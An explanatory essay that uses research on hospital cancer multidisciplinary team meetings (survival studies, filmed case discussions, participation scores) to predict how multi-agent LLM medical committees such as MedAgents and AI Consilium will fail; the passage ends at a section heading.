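# What Research on Hospital Multidisciplinary Teams Predicts for AI Committees

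## Hospital team meetings and the AI committees modelled on them

A multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting is a regular meeting where specialists from several professions review patients one by one and recommend treatment. Hospitals rely on these meetings most in cancer care, and outside the United Kingdom a cancer MDT meeting is usually called a tumour board. Since 2023, software developers have copied the format. They run a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to text) several times, instruct it to act as a different specialist in each run, and pass messages between the runs until the system produces a joint answer. Such a system is an AI committee, and each simulated specialist is an agent.

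Researchers have observed, scored and audited hospital team meetings for decades and know a good deal about how these meetings go wrong. AI committees have been studied for much less time, mostly on exam questions and published case reports. The hospital research could help predict the faults of AI committees, but only if researchers can tell which human faults have causes that machines share.

### The hospital meeting

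The British form of the meeting goes back to the Expert Advisory Group on Cancer's *A policy framework for commissioning cancer services* (1995), better known as the Calman–Hine report after the chief medical officers of England and Wales who received it. At the time, a patient's treatment depended heavily on where the patient lived. Robert Haward of the University of Leeds explained in a talk that the evidence for this came from cancer registries and audits, not from randomised trials, and that a public sense of unequal access added political pressure (summarised in Leonard, 2000, *The Association of Cancer Physicians Breast Cancer Forum*). *The impact of the Calman–Hine report on the processes and outcomes* (Morris, Haward and colleagues, 2006) describes the main recommendation as concentrating care in teams that each specialise in cancer at one site in the body.

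According to *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, national guidelines in the Netherlands, France, the United States and Australia also call for nearly all cancer patients to be discussed at such a meeting before their first treatment, although the evidence that this lengthens or improves their lives is not strong. American tumour boards are older than the British meetings, but for most of their history they served mainly to educate doctors (*Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*).

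Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Successful strategies in implementing a multidisciplinary team working*, list the usual members: surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, specialist cancer nurses, other physicians and a coordinator, who typically meet every week. The chair is most often a surgeon, though some teams have no chair. In the UK the meeting is compulsory, and surgery, oncology, radiology, pathology and nursing must all attend and contribute on every patient (*Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*). The Department of Health's definition of a team, quoted in *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, also requires each member to be able to "contribute independently" to the decisions. English inspectors check who belongs to a team and whether it has protocols for referral. Leadership, team dynamics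 and communication also affect decisions, but they are much harder to turn into measurable standards, according to GM Cancer's *GM MDT Standards* (2023), written for Greater Manchester.

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is a 74-year-old former smoker whose GP has sent her to hospital with a cough that will not clear. The chest clinic orders scans and a biopsy and refers her to the lung cancer meeting, where the coordinator puts her on the list and chases the results. At the meeting, the chest physician who saw her gives her history, including lung function at about half the expected level. The radiologist shows the scans, which reveal a 2.4-centimetre tumour in the right lung and a slightly enlarged lymph node in the middle of the chest. The pathologist confirms that the biopsy contains cancer. The surgeon would like to remove the affected lobe, but the oncologist doubts that Mrs Hale's lungs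 would withstand surgery and prefers focused radiotherapy. The specialist nurse has learned from talking to Mrs Hale that she looks after a husband with dementia and dreads a long stay in hospital. The chair sums up the plan, which is to sample the lymph node first and, if it is clear, offer Mrs Hale the choice between the two treatments.

Mrs Hale is not at the meeting. Patients normally do not attend, so the team hears their wishes only if a member reports them. The recommendation becomes a plan only after her consultant has discussed it with her. In many cases, the team does not reach a decision at the first attempt. Soukup and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which teams failed to reach a decision in 27% to 52% of cases.

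### How developers build an AI committee

Every agent runs on a base model, the trained language model that produces its text, and often the whole committee uses the same one. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on a benchmark in which the model under test chooses the specialties, writes every specialist's opinion, casts every vote and edits the report. Agents built this way share the model's errors, which conflicts with the idea that members contribute independently.

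The surgeon and the radiologist then differ only in their role prompt, an instruction to act as one or the other. Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such prompts in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hundred gastrointestinal cancer cases that a real tumour board had decided, and prompted it separately as a surgical, a medical and a radiation oncologist. Between 94% and 99% of the answers used the vocabulary of the assigned specialty, yet all three roles produced the same recommendation in 72 cases. This agreement alone is weak evidence that the prompts don't change the model's judgement, because three human specialists would also agree on many routine cases. But the use of specialty language had no detectable relation to whether an answer matched the board's, and the "surgeon" recommended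 treatments outside surgery in 61% of cases. Role prompts seem to reproduce a specialist's vocabulary more reliably than a specialist's judgement.

Developers must also decide what each agent gets to read. Hospitals face a similar problem when members join by video, and Cancer Australia's *Setting-up a new meeting* advises giving them the same slides and scans as the people in the room. In AI Consilium, every agent receives the same case text and writes its first opinion without seeing the others'. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, built a system closer to a real department, with seven agents that speak in a fixed order. The early speakers, including a resident, a radiologist and a neurologist, read the patient's record and whichever earlier reports they need, while later speakers read the full transcript. The radiologist agent received only a written description of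 the images.

Finally, the program has to end the discussion. It may count votes on a draft, compare the agents' answers and stop when they match, or hand everything to a synthesiser, the agent or program step that turns the members' contributions into one final answer. Most designs combine these methods and cap the number of rounds.

In Bai and colleagues' department, a chair agent rules alone. They ran it on 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, replaying the same case reports and risk assessments each time. The chair ruled for immediate surgery in 57% of runs when its style wasn't described, 93% when rules made it autocratic, and 2% when rules made it avoidant. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effect can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone. The changes mainly affected the timing of surgery, as even the avoidant chair still planned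 surgery in 88% of runs.

### Mrs Hale before three agents

A committee might have three agents, a thoracic surgeon, a radiologist and an oncologist, all running on one base model, and a synthesiser that writes on their behalf. The program sends the model a typed summary of Mrs Hale's case (her age, smoking history, lung function, scan report and biopsy result) three times, each time with a different role prompt. The surgeon's reply recommends removing the lobe, the radiologist's recommends sampling the lymph node, and the oncologist's recommends focused radiotherapy because her lungs are weak.

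The synthesiser drafts a report from the three opinions, recommending surgery after further breathing tests. In the first round, the program sends the draft to each agent and asks for a yes or no vote with reasons. The surgeon votes yes. The radiologist votes no because the draft omits the lymph node, and the oncologist votes no because it treats surgery as settled. The synthesiser rewrites the report to recommend sampling the node and, if it is clear, using the breathing tests to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. In the second round, all three agents vote yes, so the program ends the voting and a last call to the model produces the final wording.

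The committee's answer is close to the hospital team's, but it leaves out Mrs Hale's husband. The hospital nurse knew a fact that nobody else did, but no agent is in that position because the designer gave all three the same summary. If the summary's writer left the husband out, the agents can't recover that information, however many rounds they run. Splitting the facts between agents creates a different risk, which psychologists study as a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the right one appears only when members pool what they alone know.

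### MedAgents and its successors

The three-agent committee is a simplified version of the system for multiple-choice medical questions that Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe in *MedAgents*. In that system, one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, plays every role. The model first lists the specialties relevant to the question (five in most of the experiments) and to the answer options (two). It writes an analysis as an expert in each specialty, condenses the analyses into a report, and then votes on the report as each expert. An expert who votes no must propose a change, and the model revises the report and repeats the vote until every expert approves or five attempts have passed. The model then uses the report to choose an answer.

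With GPT-4, the system averaged 86.7% over nine sets of questions. The best competing method that also worked without sample questions and answers averaged 83.0%. It draws several answers from a single model and keeps the most common one. Tang and colleagues then added the stages one by one on MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. A single model reasoning step by step scored 55%. The separate expert analyses raised this to 62%, the summary to 65%, and the rounds of voting and revision to 67%. The discussion among experts, which is the part of the design most like a meeting, therefore added only two of the twelve points. However, an examination question already contains all the facts a candidate needs, which leaves a discussion little to add.

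Variety among the roles did seem to help. With GPT-3.5, six experts from different specialties scored 64.1% on MedQA, while six from the same specialty scored 59.2%, a gap of about 15 questions in a sample of 300. On a second set of questions, the gap was close to one percentage point. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Stifini and colleagues, who used GPT-5, a much stronger model, and tested treatment planning rather than exam questions.

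*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) added agents to run the committee. A moderator sorts cases by difficulty, a recruiter assembles the specialists, and the specialists choose whether to speak and to whom. If they still disagree at the end of a round, the moderator sends each of them feedback. A separate decision-maker writes the answer. The system came first on seven of ten medical benchmarks.

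Later designs have mostly varied these parts. Multi-Agent Conversation (2025) puts several doctor agents under a supervisor, and MDTeamGPT (2025) is meant to improve as it carries out consultations. Model Confrontation and Collaboration (2026) stages a debate between different base models. EvoMDT (2026) gives its agents access to outside documents. D2MDT (2026) organises its agents by hospital department, uses electronic health records and is meant to reduce repetitive rounds.

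AI Consilium, from October 2026, adapts the MedAgents procedure to open-ended reports on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Bokov and colleagues recorded 3,040 consultations. The agents unanimously accepted the first draft in 39.6% of them and had reached unanimity in 97.8% by the end. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, voted against every first draft in every role, yet still ended in full agreement about 98% of the time. Hospital teams have much lower rates of agreement, but they can postpone a case for a week if a scan is missing, whereas these agents had a finished case report and a procedure that pushed towards an answer. Bokov and colleagues warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality. A finaliser also writes the delivered opinion after the voting has ended, so no agent votes on the text that a doctor would read.

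### Which human failures should carry over

Whether a finding about hospital teams predicts anything about AI committees depends on what caused it.

Some failures come from how information is distributed and exchanged. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, review evidence that meetings present scans and pathology well but the patient's circumstances and point of view poorly. An AI committee whose case summary has the same gap will miss the same things. Such failures should carry over to AI committees because they would affect any group that bases its decisions on what its members tell one another.

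The social habits of hospital teams are a less certain guide to how AI committees will behave. Language models learn from human writing and may have absorbed these habits from it. Soukup and colleagues report that professional hierarchy often shuts nurses out of the discussion in hospitals. In AI committees, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found authority bias, meaning the acceptance of a claim because of the speaker's role instead of the evidence for it, in 28.76% of cases. Such failures may carry over from human teams, but the similarity does not show that they have the same cause. A committee might defer to its senior role because the synthesiser's prompt gives that role extra weight, in which case the cause is an instruction that a developer can delete.

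Some failures in hospital teams stem from members' bodies, careers and workloads. Doctors without protected time for the meeting, for example, are less likely to attend, while an agent takes part whenever the program calls it. Such failures should not carry over to AI committees unless the agents face a comparable constraint, which they occasionally do. A consultation in AI Consilium used on average between 107,000 and 133,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). That cost gives developers a reason to limit the rounds, and a tight limit could cut a discussion short much as an overfull agenda does in a hospital meeting.

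In practice the causes occur together. If the nurse at Mrs Hale's meeting says nothing about the husband, she may expect the surgeon to dismiss it, the chair may still have thirty patients to get through, or she may assume that everyone already knows. A study that records only her silence doesn't show which of these was the reason, so it gives no grounds for a prediction about AI committees. An experiment that varies who knows what, while holding rank and time pressure constant, isolates a cause that can also affect an AI committee.

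## Whether the meetings improve care

No experiment has settled whether team meetings help cancer patients. Many countries have made the meetings compulsory. Basta, Baur and colleagues (2016) point out in *Is there a Benefit of Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meetings for Patients* that this leaves no comparable group of patients treated without them. Researchers have instead compared regions that adopted the meetings at different times, or hospitals that hold them with hospitals that don't. Two large studies of this kind, one Scottish and one American, reached different conclusions.

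### Glasgow before and after 1995

In the early 1990s, the director of public health for Greater Glasgow learned that breast cancer survival varied widely between the area's hospitals. The hospital with the best survival already used a team, so in October 1995 the health board set up teams throughout its area. Neighbouring health boards in the west of Scotland made no similar change until about 2000, and until then their surgeons decided alone on operations and the treatment that followed.

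*Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) used this difference to compare deaths in the two areas before and after the reform. The study covered 13,722 women from the Scottish cancer registry who developed symptomatic invasive breast cancer between 1990 and 2000. Before the reform, Glasgow's patients died of breast cancer at a rate 11% higher than patients in the neighbouring area, after adjustment for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis. After it, their rate was 18% lower, and their death rate from all causes was 11% lower. The unadjusted survival figures show the same reversal.

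| Women alive or not dead of breast cancer after five years | January 1990 to September 1995 | October 1995 to December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greater Glasgow | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Neighbouring areas | 73.6% | 75.9% |

The neighbouring areas matter because breast cancer survival was rising everywhere. Without them, the teams would have seemed responsible for Glasgow's whole gain of 7.9 percentage points, even though survival elsewhere rose by 2.3 points without teams.

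But the reform included more than a weekly meeting. A specialist surgeon who performed more than 50 breast cancer operations a year led each of the five new teams. The teams followed written guidelines and audited their results, and their lead clinicians regularly reviewed these audits with the director of public health. Doctors who operated on small numbers of patients outside the five centres had to stop treating breast cancer. Five-year survival at Glasgow's hospitals ranged from 37% to 77% before the reform and from 79% to 80% afterwards. Chance widened the earlier range, since some hospitals had very few patients, but closing the weakest services would have raised the average even without the meetings.

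Kesson and colleagues reply that specialist surgery is unlikely to explain the whole result. Earlier research had estimated that having a specialist surgeon lowered the risk of death by 11% to 17%. Many Glasgow women already had such a surgeon before 1995, so sending the rest to specialists should have produced only a modest gain. This is a reasonable argument against surgery as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the guidelines or the audits. The age pattern gives some reason to suspect the guidelines. The fall in breast cancer deaths was clear only among women aged 65 and over, and strongest among those over 80. Kesson and colleagues suggest that guidelines with no age limit gave doctors the confidence to treat older women actively, and a written guideline could give a surgeon working alone the same confidence.

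The registry also did not record tumour size until 1997, so nobody could check whether Glasgow's later patients had smaller tumours than its earlier ones. Two of the study's authors had taken part in the reform, one as the writer of the guidelines and the other as director of public health.

### Tumour boards in the Veterans Affairs hospitals

In *Do tumor boards improve quality cancer care*, Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) asked 138 US Veterans Affairs hospitals whether they had a tumour board. They then linked the answers to the records of patients diagnosed with cancer between 2001 and 2004, and compared the hospitals on 27 measures. Most of these recorded whether patients received a particular treatment, often the one recommended for their stage of disease, and a few recorded survival.

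According to The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care*, 35 hospitals had no tumor board, 62 had one and 41 had several, usually divided by type of cancer. Three-year survival in colon cancer was 57.5% at hospitals without a board, 58.2% at those with a general board and 60.2% at those with a colorectal board. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. One-year survival in non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, was close to 40% in all three groups.

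Seven of the 27 measures did differ by the usual statistical standard, but that standard gives a false positive in about one of every twenty tests, so chance alone should produce one or two differences in a study of this size. When Keating and colleagues tightened the standard to account for the number of tests, only one difference remained significant. Patients with small cell lung cancer that had not spread widely received both chemotherapy and radiotherapy in about 62% of cases at hospitals with a board, and in 28% at hospitals without one. That gap is large, and a meeting might be expected to help with this treatment because it requires two specialties to coordinate. Two other differences were close to significant under the stricter standard, and both counted partly against the boards. In one, patients with an aggressive lymphoma were less likely to get the drug rituximab with their chemotherapy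 at hospitals with a general board (75%) than at hospitals with none (89%).

The study's main weakness is that it recorded whether a hospital had a board, not whether the board had discussed the patient. A hospital whose board saw a handful of difficult cases each month counted the same as one whose board saw every patient. Keating, in *Expert Point of View*, adds that the measures mostly tested whether doctors followed accepted guidelines. A board may do little to improve adherence to guidelines and still help patients whose treatment no guideline settles.

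### Why the two studies can disagree

Glasgow introduced specialists, guidelines, audit and meetings together, whereas the VA study examined the effect of having a board. If the other changes produced most of Glasgow's gain, a board on its own would make little difference, which is roughly what Keating and colleagues found. The starting points may also have differed. Some Glasgow women had surgeons who rarely treated the disease. VA cancer care, by Keating's account, was already at least as good as the care older Americans received through Medicare, the public insurance scheme, so a board may have had less to improve.

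The two studies also examined different kinds of meeting. In Glasgow, each team had to include specified professions and agree every week on further treatment for individual patients. The VA survey counted anything a hospital called a tumour board, and only 31% of those boards included a palliative care specialist. ecancer's *Oncologist participation in tumour board meetings may be associated with improved outcomes* notes that some American boards serve only as teaching sessions. It also reports on a later study by Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015), *Tumor Board Participation Among Physicians Caring for Patients*, which tried to link attendance more directly to individual patients' care. They surveyed 1,601 oncologists and surgeons about the boards they attended, and examined the care of 4,620 people with lung or colorectal cancer. They found that attendance was associated with better outcomes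 in some subtypes of disease but had few links with survival overall. Kehl cautioned that without randomisation the study could not show that attendance had caused the better outcomes.

Neither the Scottish nor the American researchers assigned patients or hospitals at random. Hospitals that choose to start a board probably differ from those that don't, in size or in the patients they attract, and statistical adjustment removes only the recorded differences. Meetings may work well when the right people attend and the decision counts, and the VA study may have averaged good boards with useless ones. Even together, the two studies can't distinguish that explanation from the possibility that any improvement came from specialists and guidelines.

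### What the survival reviews add

Researchers have since pooled dozens of smaller studies, and the combined results look much more favourable. Huang, Mihalache and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multidisciplinary Cancer Conferences on Overall Survival*, combined 59 studies with 134,287 patients and found a death rate about a third lower with the meetings. *Management changes and survival outcomes for cancer patients after multidisciplinary team discussion* (2025) covers 37 studies that compared death rates after adjusting for other differences between patients. In all 37, patients whose cases a team had reviewed had a lower risk of death, but the estimated reduction ranged from 4% to 90%.

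A discussion lasting a few minutes is unlikely to prevent nine deaths in ten. The largest figures probably arise because the patients who reach a meeting are healthier to begin with. *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,837 patients in Sweden, one in five of whom were never discussed by a team. The odds of being discussed were about a quarter as high for patients in their eighties as for younger patients, and patients with the most advanced disease were also less likely to be discussed. Researchers can adjust for age and stage, but a doctor who decides that a patient is too frail to present may be relying on information that no registry records.

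Timing can mislead in a similar way. Freytag, Herrlinger and colleagues (2020), in *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case*, matched Bonn patients whose cases had been discussed at a tumour board to patients whose cases had not. Those with three or more meetings lived longer than those with none, yet their tumours responded no better to treatment and came back no later. Patients had to survive long enough to be discussed three times, so that group would outlive the others even if the meetings did nothing, an effect statisticians call immortal time bias.

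The problem of simultaneous reforms also occurs outside Glasgow. Qasem, Aldamen and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary team management and the survival of head and neck cancer patients*, reviewed nine studies of existing records and found a 13% lower death rate with team care. In one study, an American hospital started its tumour board after hiring a surgeon with specialist training in these cancers. In Taiwan, which supplied most of the patients, the national insurer paid hospitals extra for cases that a team had managed. Qasem and colleagues therefore describe the benefit as an association, not proof of cause.

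The estimates for single cancers are more believable than the overall ones. The 2025 review estimates a 14% reduction for breast cancer, close to the 18% found in Glasgow. Patients probably do somewhat better under organised team care, but it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from the discussion at meetings.

### Changed plans and better plans

Because it is hard to attribute survival to the meetings, many researchers count how often a meeting changes the plan that the patient's doctor brought to it. The 2011 review of 37 studies that Soukup and colleagues cite found that meetings changed the plan in 2% to 52% of cases, and that the team's decision could not be carried out in 1% to 16% of cases.

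Schweiger and colleagues covered 85 studies from 2011 to November 2025, leaving out those on survival, and the share of patients whose treatment changed still varied as widely as before. Meetings changed treatment for 10.6% of patients in a study of lung cancer and 72.2% in a study of growths in the pancreas. Some of this variation reflects the information available to the team. In the pancreatic study, most changes resulted from a second look at the scans. In a study of pancreatic and upper digestive disease, a quarter of plans changed, usually because the team asked for more tests. Teams also changed plans more often when the presenting doctor had less than 15 years' experience.

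Suppose Mrs Hale's chest physician wrote "surgery" on the referral form and the meeting chose a lymph node test instead. A researcher counting changes would count this one whether the new plan was better or worse. The physician may have meant "surgery" only as a first thought, to be revised once the scans were in. Or the radiologist's written report might have been enough to change the physician's mind without any discussion. A high rate of change shows that second opinions often differed from first ones, which is common even among competent doctors.

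To show that meetings improve care, researchers have to check the changes against what turned out to be true. Basta and colleagues did this for diagnoses at a clinic for digestive cancers in Amsterdam. Over 74 meetings, the teams changed the referring doctor's diagnosis or staging for 121 of 551 patients. Laboratory results or later follow-up showed that 120 of these changes were right and one was wrong. For 33 patients, the teams corrected a diagnosis of cancer to a harmless condition. The teams also gave 30 patients an incorrect diagnosis. Since only one of the changes was wrong, nearly all of these were the referring doctor's mistakes that the teams had failed to correct.

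This is much stronger evidence than a count of changed plans, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion. Before each meeting, a specialised radiologist had re-read the patient's scans, and the clinic had ordered new ones where the old were missing or out of date. One good radiologist might have caught many of the same errors without a team. A correct diagnosis was more likely when the treating doctor, who had examined the patient that morning, presented the case. The length of the meeting and the number of patients on the list made no detectable difference. Treatment plans are harder to check this way than diagnoses, because nobody finds out how the patient would have fared on the plan the team rejected.

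Schweiger and colleagues also found that the meetings' basic problems had changed little since 2011. Studies kept reporting unclear leadership, absent specialists, incomplete information and too little time to prepare, and growing numbers of cancer patients had made these problems worse.

### A fair opponent for a committee

Meetings take a lot of time and money. In the studies that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed, Swedish doctors spent an average of 4.1 hours on each board, including preparation and follow-up, and each case discussed cost about €212. In one British study, the estimated cost averaged £133 per patient and ranged from £32 to £313 across teams. In another, it was as much as £415 for a new patient. These figures are rough, because only five of the 85 studies examined the resources that meetings need, and they didn't all count the same things. But the costs are large enough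 to ask what a single doctor could do with the same money.

A fair test would compare the team with the best single specialist available, who would get the re-read scans, the pathology report, the nurse's notes, the guidelines and a comparable amount of paid time. If the team still did better, researchers could credit the discussion. The surgeons in the areas around Glasgow were a much weaker comparison, since they had neither the teams' guidelines nor their audits. Comparing the team with its average member is also too easy a test, because a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one. The researchers would have to pick the specialist beforehand, based on past performance, since whoever scores highest on the test cases has partly been lucky.

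Hospitals have never run this comparison on a large scale, and it would be awkward to arrange. It is fairly easy with AI committees, because a developer can give the same case to a committee and to a single model, so neither gets healthier patients. The single model should be the strongest in the committee, and it should receive the same documents and the same amount of computing, to use for longer reasoning or several attempts. Otherwise, a committee that beats a single quick reply may do so only because it used more computing. Tang and colleagues made part of this comparison when they tested MedAgents against repeated answers from a single model.

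The developer still needs a way to tell which answer is right. Real cases have no answer key, unlike exam questions, so studies of AI in cancer care often use the recommendation of a hospital's own tumour board as the correct answer. Little is known about whether boards choose better treatments than a well-informed specialist would, so a system that agrees with the board has matched normal practice but may not have found the best treatment.

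## Who speaks: 822 filmed case discussions

Any benefit that discussion adds beyond a second look at the scans has to come from what members ask and tell one another. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2020) recorded these exchanges in unusual detail in *A multicentre cross-sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*. Between September 2015 and July 2016, they filmed three English teams, for breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancer, each at a different university hospital. They placed a small camera among the meeting-room equipment and gave members time to get used to it by discarding the first two of each team's twelve meetings. The other 30 meetings involved 44 members and 822 cases.

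The average discussion lasted two and a half to three minutes, with the shortest taking six seconds and the longest a quarter of an hour. The colorectal team usually discussed about 20 patients in an hour, while the gynaecological team discussed about 43 in almost three hours.

### How much each profession talked

Soukup, Lamb and colleagues transcribed 24 of the discussions, eight from each team, and calculated each profession's share of the talk (*Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, 2023).

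| Share of talk | Breast | Colorectal | Gynaecological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 39% | 63% | 40% |
| Oncologists | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Radiologists | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Pathologists | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| Specialist nurses | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Coordinators | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |

Surgeons did 47% of the talking on average, and specialist nurses did about 10% across the three teams. The paper's abstract gives 4% for nurses, but the detailed results show that this is the breast team's figure. Coordinators, whose role is administrative, hardly spoke. The three teams had twelve surgeons and twelve specialist nurses on their lists, so headcount alone doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, although not everyone came every week.

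In the colorectal team, the oncologist and the pathologist joined by video from another hospital, which may be why they said so little. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, another analysis of the same films, counts equipment failures in 36 of the colorectal team's 185 cases and in only two of the other teams' cases. Nearly all were failed connections to another site. But Soukup and colleagues chose the transcribed cases partly for clear sound, which would tend to leave out the worst failures. The video link may therefore have discouraged these two members even when it worked.

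Speaking time is also a poor measure of influence. In one breast case, the surgeons and the radiologist had agreed to reassure the patient and discharge her. A nurse then asked whether anyone wanted to see the abscess. After three minutes of discussion, the team decided to review her in clinic instead.

*Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, which uses the same 24 transcripts, reports that all five required professions contributed in two of them (8%). In just over half, only two or three professions took part.

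These percentages come from 72 minutes of talk out of 55 hours. With eight cases per team, one unusual discussion could move a profession's share by several points, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But the general pattern, with surgeons contributing most and nurses little, also appears in most of the larger samples that observers have scored.

### What raised and lowered the scores

Trained observers scored all 822 cases on a sheet called MDT-MODe, which rates each item from 1 to 5. Six items cover the information presented: the patient's history, scans, pathology, other illnesses, personal circumstances and views on treatment. The rest rate what each profession contributed. Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016) define the scores in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. If the nurse who has talked to Mrs Hale gives a full account of her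 husband's dementia and her fear of a long hospital stay, the item for personal circumstances scores 5. Good second-hand knowledge, such as a detailed letter from her GP, scores 3. If nobody knows anything about her home life, the item scores 1. A profession scores 5 for a clear contribution, 3 for a vague one and 1 for none.

Soukup and colleagues then ran one regression for the contribution score and one for the information score. A regression estimates how much a score changes with each factor while the other factors stay the same. Together, the factors accounted for 52% of the variation in contribution scores (R² = 0.52) and 28% in information scores. Both scores averaged about 12 points.

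| Change in score for each extra | Contribution | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Answer, opinion or piece of information given | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Person present | no clear effect | +0.16 |
| Minute left per remaining patient | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Logistical problem | −0.44 | −0.71 |
| Decision already made at the meeting | −0.07 | no clear effect |

Clinically complex cases also scored higher on both. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* reports at least one logistical problem in about four in ten cases. Scan or pathology results were not ready in 123 cases, and the team could not decide in 107 because a member it needed was absent.

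Part of this result follows from how the variables were measured. A silent profession scores 1, so the contribution score rises whenever one more profession speaks, and the observers also counted that speech as questions or answers. The information score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a missing pathology report both lowers the pathology item and enters the regression as a logistical problem. The score more closely tied to talking also has the higher R², which fits this explanation.

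A low score can also be harmless. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* (Gouliaev, Berg and colleagues, 2024) used the same sheet and scored surgeons 4.64 in Norway but 3.21 in Denmark. The Danish meetings included patients whom surgery could not cure, and the surgeons had nothing to add about them.

Soukup and colleagues also did not link the scores to what later happened to patients, so the regression shows which discussions were fuller but not whether fuller discussions led to better plans. It also can't show that equal participation helps. The colorectal team had the highest combined score of the three, although surgeons did most of the talking and the equipment failed most often. It also had the most complex cases, and three teams are too few to separate these influences.

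### The second half of the meeting

A team member told Cancer Research UK in 2017 that their meeting sometimes covered 70 patients after a full day of clinics, and asked who would want to be the last one discussed. The worry seems reasonable, because between the first and second halves of the filmed meetings, the average contribution score fell from 13.1 to 10.6 and the information score from 12.3 to 11.6. Members asked 5.2 questions per case, down from 7.2. They agreed and joked less, and showed more tension and disagreement. Soukup and colleagues put the best period at roughly the first 20 patients, but the gynaecological team discussed at least 35 at every meeting.

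They favour tiredness as the explanation, but other things changed as well. The later cases were simpler, and simple cases need less discussion. The teams had slightly less time left for each patient. People also left during the second half, and a profession with nobody present scores 1. The contribution score still fell slightly with every decision after the regression adjusted for complexity, time and the number of people present, so these changes probably don't explain the whole decline. By that estimate, the score for a patient discussed after 20 others would be 1.4 points lower. The regression also gives a separate drop of 1.5 points for the second half as a whole, but this is less certain, because in a simpler version of the model the drop was about 0.5 points and could have been due to chance.

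*Relationships Between Communication, Time Pressure, Workload, Task Complexity, Logistical Issues* compares the same 822 cases by type of remark. Members agreed with one another and asked for basic information less often later in the meeting. The correlations were weak (−0.21 and −0.16, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), so a case's place on the list explains only a small part of how people talked about it.

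The transcripts offer more direct signs of tiredness. Soukup and colleagues counted pauses, unfinished sentences, interruptions, laughter and similar breaks in speech, and found 45% more in the second half. The breast team accounted for 408 of the 522 extra breaks, while the other two teams had increases of 14% and 18%. Each team had only four transcribed cases from each half, so one or two lively discussions in the breast team could have produced most of the increase.

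*Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue* (Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues, 2019) provides better support, from a different breast team at a London teaching hospital. In ten meetings that averaged three hours and 55 patients, the information score fell from 16.4 in the first half to 15.1 in the second, and the contribution score fell from 22.7 to 21.5. The information score stopped falling after the team introduced a ten-minute break, as one would expect if tiredness were a cause.

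### What goes missing when nurses are quiet

Specialist nurses often know things about a patient that no scan shows. Observers have published item-by-item scores for several other teams, which are listed here in order of how vocal their nurses were, from most to least.

| Team | Nurses' contribution | Personal circumstances | Patient's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, colorectal | 3.48 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
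| London, breast | 3.23 | 2.44 | 2.47 |
| London, lung | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.21 |
| London, second breast team | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.47 |
| London, urology | 1.18 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Norway, lung (three teams) | silent or absent | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Denmark, lung (three teams) | silent or absent | 1.30 | 1.00 |

*Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management* reports the second breast team's scores, which cover 346 patients. Surgeons in that team scored 4.65. Soukup and colleagues observed the other four London teams between 2010 and 2014, covering 1,045 cases in all. In the two teams where nurses contributed most, patients' views were also conveyed best. Across individual cases, scores for nurses' contributions, patients' views and personal circumstances also tended to rise and fall together. These items belonged to a wider group that also included the patient's history and the oncologist's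 contribution, and teams were more likely to reach a decision when the whole group scored well.

Some of the association between quiet nurses and the gap is automatic, because a nurse who reports a patient's wishes raises two scores at once. The teams also treated different cancers in different hospitals, so the association doesn't establish that quiet nurses cause the gap.

The Scandinavian meetings suggest another cause. Gouliaev and colleagues observed 69 cases at six meetings in early 2024. Nurses attended three of them but did not join the case discussions. In all 47 Danish cases, the patient's views got the lowest possible score and the scans got the highest. Gouliaev and colleagues suggest that the fast diagnostic pathway is partly responsible, because many patients had not yet heard that they had lung cancer when the team discussed them. A nurse would have had no patient's views to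 report in those cases, even if she felt confident about speaking.

The people who run these meetings may not notice the gap. In a survey by the same researchers, six of Denmark's 13 lung cancer centres said patients' preferences were part of the discussion, and three more said they partly were. The three hospitals the researchers visited may have been among the other four, but some centres may instead have overestimated how often preferences came up.

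### Equal turns and unequal influence

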